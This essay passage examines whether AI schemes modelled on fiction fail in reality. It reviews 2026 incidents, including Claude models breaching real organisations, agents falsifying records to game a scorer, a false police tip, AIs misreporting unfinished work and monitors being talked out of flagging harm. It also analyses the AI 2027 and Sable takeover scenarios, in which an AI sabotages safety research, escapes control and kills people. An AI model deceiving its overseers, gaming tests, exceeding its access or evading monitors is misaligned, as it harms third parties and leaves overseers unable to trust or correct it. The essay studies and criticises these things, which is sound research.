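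These agents resembled the cooperative victims in fiction more than either maintainer did. They had some reason to go along, since many had the same problem. Still, a message that a careful person would question may work very well on a large group of similar AI agents.

METR had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. It couldn't question the main model, and its records left out a small part of the activity. The agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, although METR saw only small-scale tests of such falsification. METR's figures are therefore estimates, but its finding about motive rests on a great many messages in which the agents discussed the scorer.

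### The breaches at Anthropic's partner

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside partner had mistakenly left it open during setup.

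| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's systems | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
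| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually accepted that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The agents did not need to deceive any employee at the three organisations.

At first, Anthropic blamed the setup more than the models, which seemed to believe everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew part of that explanation. It now thinks the models were reckless about possible harm and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

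The strongest evidence for this came when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with changes. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model pieces of the original evidence without the rest of the run, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

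Douglas and colleagues illustrated a similar problem with a model that guesses an author's name and then treats its guess as a fact. Mythos 5 had written early on that it was in a simulation, and it kept interpreting new evidence to fit. When automatic scanners started to install its software, it took them to be scripted actors in the exercise. The fresh copies had no such earlier claim to stay consistent with, but they also weren't in the middle of a task, so the difference could equally come from having less reason to look for excuses.

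Anthropic found no sign in these four incidents that a model had any goal beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

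### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists cases the company considers much less severe than the earlier incidents. For example, Claude got around restrictions to reach data that was behind a fee. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

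In one of these incidents, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the model was instructed not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but was not explicitly forbidden to submit forms. The police learned of the incident in October and called the delay unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said the same day that AI companies must now notify those affected by such incidents.

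In a thriller, a false tip like this would be the first move in framing someone. Haiku showed no sign of having a further plan and was probably just filling in a form it came across during an automated test. A false tip can still waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person.

### Imitation or problem solving

Most of these incidents look more like attempts to finish a task than imitations of fiction. Novels seldom seem to involve 700 conspirators breaking into a company to find out how their exam will be marked. The goals came from the tasks, and the methods came mostly from technical knowledge, which a model can learn from manuals and security reports.

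They also resemble misbehaviour in everyday work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, is one researcher's account of using AI, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on difficult projects. The models often claimed to have finished when they hadn't, played down problems, and on very hard tasks sometimes cheated without saying so clearly. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", and suspects that training rewarded work that looked good when graders couldn't easily check it. He doesn't think the models had coherent hidden goals or meant to sabotage anything.

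That explanation fits the Hugging Face attack well, since the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. It fits the Anthropic incidents less well. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

Of these agents, MJ Rathbun is the most likely to have been imitating fiction. Its operator gave it a role to play, and its article reads like the public denunciations that people post during online feuds. Most of those denunciations are real, however, so the agent could have learned to write one without reading any fiction. Shambaugh thinks it makes no practical difference whether the agent was playing a character, since it published the article either way.

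The agent's written reasoning can't establish where the behaviour came from, because a model may leave things out or, like Mythos 5, use the reasoning to talk itself into an action. Experiments would be more useful. Researchers could set up copies of MJ Rathbun with different personality files, reject their code, and count how many attack the maintainer. If the attacks disappeared with a neutral file, the role would probably be the main cause. For the hacking cases, researchers could rerun the tests with tasks the agents can solve within the rules. Any misbehaviour caused only by frustration with an impossible task should then stop, though AISI's results suggest that some misbehaviour would continue.

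Neither experiment would show what the models had learned from fiction, because that would require changing their training text. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Stories would be an unlikely source if the behaviour grew during training on impossible tasks with automatic scoring, but they would remain a possible one if it was already there after pretraining.

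### Whether only social schemes fail

Both maintainers refused, while the agents that attacked computer systems got in. The Record drew a similar distinction between the AISI case, where the agent relied mainly on deceiving people, and the technical breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic. But two failures are very little evidence that AI schemes fail when they depend on people and succeed when they don't. If schemes that depend on people worked half the time, two in a row would still fail a quarter of the time.

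We are also more likely to hear about the failures. Shambaugh knew that someone had attacked him and said so publicly, but a maintainer who believed the invented identities would not have known there was anything to report.

Searching the agents' own records avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing. AISI reviewed all 122 runs. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four it had disclosed. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of those four. These searches don't cover agents like MJ Rathbun, which people run on their own computers.

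Persuasion did work in some cases. The recruiters on the agents' message board persuaded other agents to sacrifice their own tasks. The Redwood researcher found that AI reviewers often accepted misleading reports of work that other AIs had not done, occasionally even when he had told the reviewers what kind of cheating to look for. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. A company that uses one AI to check another could therefore end up with a checker that is easy to fool.

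People may not be much safer, since Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive than debate champions and professional canvassers. This doesn't contradict the maintainer's refusal, because persuading someone of an opinion is different from getting him to approve code that he can inspect. But given their result, it would be unwise to explain the refusal by assuming that AI is bad at persuasion.

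The technical schemes were less successful than they look. The agents that entered Hugging Face did not learn how to fool the scorer. The companies that Claude broke into had nothing to do with the exercise, so their systems could not have held the information it was looking for. But it hardly matters to the organisations that lost data that the intruder gained nothing from it, so whether these schemes succeeded depends, as with bank robberies, on what counts as success.

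Whether the agents' actions were checked seems to explain the outcomes better than whether the target was a person or a machine. The AISI agent failed because someone read the code. An automatic check removed Mythos 5's malicious software from the public library after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked the three breaches it disclosed in July, but it had switched them off for the tests. The outcomes are therefore better evidence of which defences were working at the time than of how good the schemes were.

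One refusal also doesn't protect the next target, since even an unlikely plan can succeed if agents try it often enough. In AISI's runs, earlier attempts helped later ones. One agent left accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

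## Takeover stories as forecasts, and the argument from implausible plots

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents took over a company or a country. Nobody can look up how often AI takeovers succeed, so anyone judging the danger has to rely on arguments, trends and stories. Two of the best-known stories come from people who study the risk and want readers to take the endings seriously. It matters more whether the plots in these stories would work than whether Iago's would, because Shakespeare never offered Iago as a forecast.

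### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are running. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and treats its developers' rules as an annoyance. It stays useful instead of trying to escape, so that OpenBrain will let it design its successor, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

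OpenBrain catches Agent-4 when an older model finds that it does better at some safety research after noise is added to its network, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, without realising that both AIs are misaligned and have made the deal for their own benefit. In 2030 the new system kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down, switches to a safer kind of AI, and people stay in control.

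Storytellers, as Ryan describes them, imagine a climax and work backwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the first ending of *AI 2027* forwards, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started again many times until they had a scenario they found plausible. In a footnote, they say the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland describes this as conditioning on success, and agrees that humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should. So the characters the writers most clearly helped to succeed are the people who stop the scheming AI.

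The authors wrote AI 2027 in chronological order, but they kept details they had begun to doubt because a rewrite would have been too much work. When they began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, so they gave the story a single leading company. By publication they suspected the race would be closer, but changing this would have affected everything else. Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI had also moved to 2028.

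Lifland also explains why a good forecast needs some unlikely events. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will never include it, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. He thinks the team probably included too few such events, although each one would have given critics something to attack.

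Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked about several steps that look convenient for the plot.

| Step in the first ending | Why it looks contrived | Lifland's reply |
|---|---|---|
| One company is well ahead | Several companies are now close together | It was a reasonable guess in early 2024, and hard to change later |
| Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal at the first attempt | Human researchers can't do this | At least 1,000 times as much thought goes into it, and passing on existing goals may be easier |
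| A superintelligent AI waits two years to strike | It already has the upper hand | It loses little by waiting and wants robots that can replace human workers, but the team didn't think much about the exact timing |

The wait makes little difference to the outcome. If Agent-4 couldn't control its successor, it would have a stronger reason to escape, which Lifland considers a worse strategy because the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips. Having a single leading company matters more. If there were several, Lifland is unsure whether rival AIs would help detect a misaligned one or cooperate with it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a scenario by Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two competitors that are a month behind. It also reconsiders whether Agent-4 would let the company shut it down. According to Lifland, an AI in Veld's version deliberately gets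 itself stolen by China.

### The story of Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. One of the book's three parts is a story. According to SuperSummary, it begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Galvanic sets Sable to work on a large set of mathematical problems, but Sable gets copies of itself out of the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. The survivors depend on Sable for treatment, and Sable needs their labour until machines can replace them.

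Some of the plot's conveniences are technical. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the makers of a 40-minute video changed parts of the story because Sable has abilities that today's most powerful models lack, though they think models could plausibly have them within a few years. For example, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words. This helps it much as Emilia's silence helps Iago, because the developers can't simply read its plans.

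Other plot choices look literary. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* notes drily that the disease's first targets are AI researchers, and finds the book's argument urgent but not well developed. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the more basic objection that the book's title leads readers to expect evidence, but the book offers vague theoretical arguments illustrated by parables and by the Sable story.

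Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, points out in his *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as only an example and say nobody can know for sure how disaster would happen. Lifland defends *AI 2027* similarly, saying that the exact events are unlikely but that the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. Both replies treat the story as an example of how the predicted outcome could happen.

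### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Chess shows that this reply can be sound, as with Deep Blue. The rating system used in chess even puts a number on predictions of who will win. A player rated D points above his opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99.

The prediction works because the ratings come from a long record of games, the rules are fixed, both players are trying to win, and they start with equal forces. If the stronger player started with few enough pieces, he would lose, however good he is.

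A conflict between people and an AI would lack most of this. There is no record of earlier conflicts of this kind, and skill at mathematics or hacking may not carry over to winning the trust of generals. People would start with the weapons, the power stations and the ability to switch the system off. It is also disputed whether an AI would try to win at all.

One answer is that a superintelligence, as *AI 2027* uses the word, is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, including politics and military strategy. If such a system existed and wanted control, I think it would probably succeed. The dispute then becomes whether anyone will build such a system, what it will want, and whether people will hand over their advantages before they notice.

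A little arithmetic helps to separate the details that matter from those that don't. Suppose there are n independent routes to a takeover, each with probability p of working, and every route requires the same conditions to be met first. Then

P(takeover) = P(shared conditions) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If the shared conditions are met and ten independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 89%. Completely refuting one route only lowers this to 87%. Real routes wouldn't be fully independent, since a defence that stops one may stop several. But if the shared conditions have only a 30% chance of being met, the probability of a takeover with all ten routes falls to 27%. "The path is only an illustration" is therefore a good reply to an objection about one route, but not to one about something every route needs.

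The biological weapon in *AI 2027* is a replaceable detail. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. The outcome he considers overdetermined is better described as loss of control than as extinction.

The shared conditions get less attention because they look less like a film. AI has to become far more capable than people, it has to have goals they wouldn't accept, and people have to fail to stop it in time. Lifland says the AI in the story is misaligned probably because that was the team's median view when they started, and that he is "generally confused" about the chance of alignment going well. The outcome also isn't settled before the committee's 6–4 vote, since two changed votes would have produced a majority for slowing down. The scenario is most open to challenge on these conditions, which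 would still have to hold if the AI used a different weapon.

The book's outcome claim has conditions too. According to a second *Book Review*, published on LessWrong, the claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably". *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to a version limited to today's techniques but complains that Yudkowsky and Soares often state or imply one without that limit. Forecasting the outcome can't make up for a weak account of the path if readers aren't sure which outcome is being forecast.

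If the path is only an illustration, the rest of the book has to support the claim. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat a case that Yudkowsky and others made mostly between 2005 and 2008. That argument may still be right, but it predates today's language models, so readers need to know how well it applies to these models. The Sable story can serve the smaller purpose of answering someone who can't imagine how software could harm anyone. Each step has to be possible for that purpose, so technical objections to the plot matter.

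### How *AI 2027* has been graded

*AI 2027* contains dated, numerical predictions, so people can check parts of it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated that progress on the numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
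|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The programming forecast clearly missed, as the score rose only 2.5 points from 72% instead of the predicted 13. The overall figure also depends on how the grader combines the measures. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average over categories because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power.

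By August 2026 the estimate had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Kokotajlo and Lifland revise their forecasts, puts AI progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. Part of the increase may come from the choice of measures, because they removed older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out badly. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers by mid-2027.

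The update lists several wrong predictions about how people and governments would behave. The scenario said the Chinese government would merge its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened. The prediction about public concern had the largest error by the authors' chosen measure, though they think a better measure would show that AI has become more prominent. They also doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the level of security predicted for OpenBrain.

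Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), had a similar mix of results. *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some errors. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he predicted, and American limits on chip exports also came earlier than predicted. The predicted rise in AI-made propaganda did not happen. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that it is easier to forecast what AI systems can do than how people will respond to them, and a takeover plot depends on both.

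A perfect grade so far also wouldn't show which ending is right, because the two endings share the same events up to the committee's vote in October 2027. Checking those events can show how well the authors predicted the setting, but not whether the schemer wins. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* adds that claims about alignment can't yet be graded like claims about test scores, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment. Research may eventually produce one.

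Critics' forecasts can also be checked. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that, by the end of 2027, nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The attack on Hugging Face already makes the prediction about scary events look doubtful. Sable's story has no dates or numerical forecasts that can be checked in the same way.

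### The argument that AI schemes will fail

The weakness of fictional plots can also be used to reassure people. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems learn to scheme from fiction.
2. Fictional schemes fail in reality.
3. Therefore, AI systems' schemes will fail.

The first premise is partly true. The training experiments show that stories can change what a model tends to do, but not that models get their methods from fiction. Most of the methods in the 2026 incidents were technical and did not have to come from novels.

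The second premise is too broad. Macari's bomb threat, the Queens robbers' intimidation and Forsyth's passport trick all worked on real people. A plan that needs little help from the author may work as well in real life as in the story.

Even if both premises were roughly true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because "learn to scheme" has two meanings. The evidence for the first premise is mostly about disposition (what a system tends to try), while the second premise is about competence (whether the methods work). A model could pick up a tendency to resist shutdown from a bad thriller and learn how to do it from an excellent textbook.

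The argument holds only if a model's methods can't be better than those in its stories. This resembles the human-level ceiling argument, the claim that a system trained only to imitate people will not become much more capable than they are. But even if there is such a ceiling, the people a model imitates include successful fraudsters and experienced intelligence officers, so their abilities, rather than Iago's luck, would set it. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model methods that nobody has written about.

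Another flaw in the argument is that even an unlikely plan can eventually succeed if it is tried repeatedly. And a failed plan can still do harm, as the attack on Shambaugh did.

The argument does support a narrower conclusion. If a model chooses a plan because it fits a dramatic scene, and the plan needs a target who won't check, the model will probably overestimate its chances. This is somewhat reassuring about today's cruder schemes, provided the targets do check. It is much less reassuring about systems that can learn from their failures or recognise a bad plan before trying it, which are the ones people worry about most.

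### How implausible plots mislead

Yudkowsky warned against using stories as evidence long before he co-wrote one about Sable. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They treated the films like history from another planet, as though an AI had once started a nuclear war there and might do so here, even though they didn't believe the films were prophecies.

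Yudkowsky thinks correcting for the usual distortions of fiction isn't enough. A forecaster can spread belief over many possibilities, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. He compares a specific idea, such as machines keeping people in capsules, to a proposition that takes 100 bits of evidence to establish, where each bit halves the possibilities. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped about 98 of those bits, because the idea came from the film rather than from evidence.

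This criticism also applies to Sable. Calling a story "just an example" keeps it from being a false claim, but Yudkowsky's complaint was that a story can influence people who know it is untrue. Lifland says the *AI 2027* team chose a scenario partly because it feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. That feeling helps a scenario get attention, but it isn't evidence, and the experiments on detailed predictions show that detail can easily raise people's estimates. A reader of *AI 2027* could guard against this by writing down separate probabilities for the shared conditions before reading the ending.

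There is little direct evidence on how much films affect people's estimates of AI risk. In a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have contributed to this opposition, but people who already distrust such machines may also like films about them. Opposing a weapon is different from expecting AI to take over. The experiments on false facts in stories give a reason to expect some effect but can't show its size.

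Stories can also lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. In 2005 the security expert Bruce Schneier began writing about "movie-plot threats", attacks so specific and vivid that officials defend against them instead of against terrorism in general. Such a defence works only if officials guess the plot correctly. Money spent protecting trains is wasted if the attackers choose a bus. Schneier preferred spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help against many plots.

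AI developers can make the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, still misbehaved in very different scenarios. A laboratory that prepared only for Agent-4's plan would watch for sabotaged safety research and might miss an agent that was cutting corners to pass a test. Reliable records of what agents do and limits on what they can access would help in both cases.

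The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because its most famous story is silly. A reader who finds Sable's engineered cancer absurd has learned very little about takeovers that don't involve one. Dismissing those takeovers too is the Linda problem's mistake in reverse, because the reader lets an absurd detail lower their estimate of how likely a much broader category is. The absurdity would be relevant if every takeover story needed the same absurd step, because that step would then be one of their shared conditions.

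Readers of thrillers may also expect a villain to give himself away by gloating or explaining his plan. Agent-4 doesn't gloat, but OpenBrain catches it, which leads to the committee's vote. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say it is very plausible that nobody would catch such a system. In the first ending, nothing more is discovered after the vote. People who warned about AI are mocked, and everyone else grows more confident with each week that passes without incident. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning. Bostrom says this might be likelier than a heroic victory over invading robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

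A lack of visible scheming is weak reassurance when nobody has looked carefully, but it still counts for something. If a hidden schemer would slip up in some years and an honest system never would, a year without incidents makes scheming somewhat less likely. Suppose careful checks would catch a schemer 60% of the time and never accuse an honest system. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance of scheming should lower that to about 9% after the checks find nothing. If the checks would catch only 5% of schemers, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. Anyone who treats both finding scheming and finding none as proof that a system is dangerous has a theory that no evidence can count against.

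### Fiction as a source of hypotheses

Yudkowsky's argument about the 98 bits also suggests a use for fiction. If the hardest part of a problem is finding possibilities worth considering, a story can help by introducing one that nobody had thought of. The possibility only has to be interesting enough to investigate, and people can then test it against real evidence.

Ronald Reagan did roughly this in June 1983, after watching *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. As Fred Kaplan tells it in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked his top general whether something like that could really happen. The general looked into it and said a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. The following year Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The film's plot was far-fetched, but it led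 Reagan to ask a question, and he got the answer from people who knew the systems.

Forsyth's passport trick was the same kind of missed opportunity. Any official who read *The Day of the Jackal* could have checked the records and found that the method worked. An official who dismissed it because the assassin was imaginary would have left the gap open for other readers to exploit.

Takeover scenarios can be useful in this way if people examine their events separately. Lifland says *AI 2027* was meant as a starting point for readers to say which events they would expect and which they wouldn't. *AI 2027* also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but he was disappointed by how few high-quality ones followed, given how much attention the original received. With only one or two well-known stories, readers tend to argue about whether those stories will come true. A larger set, including some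 in which the scheme fails for ordinary reasons, would make it easier to see which conditions recur and which events were only one author's choice.
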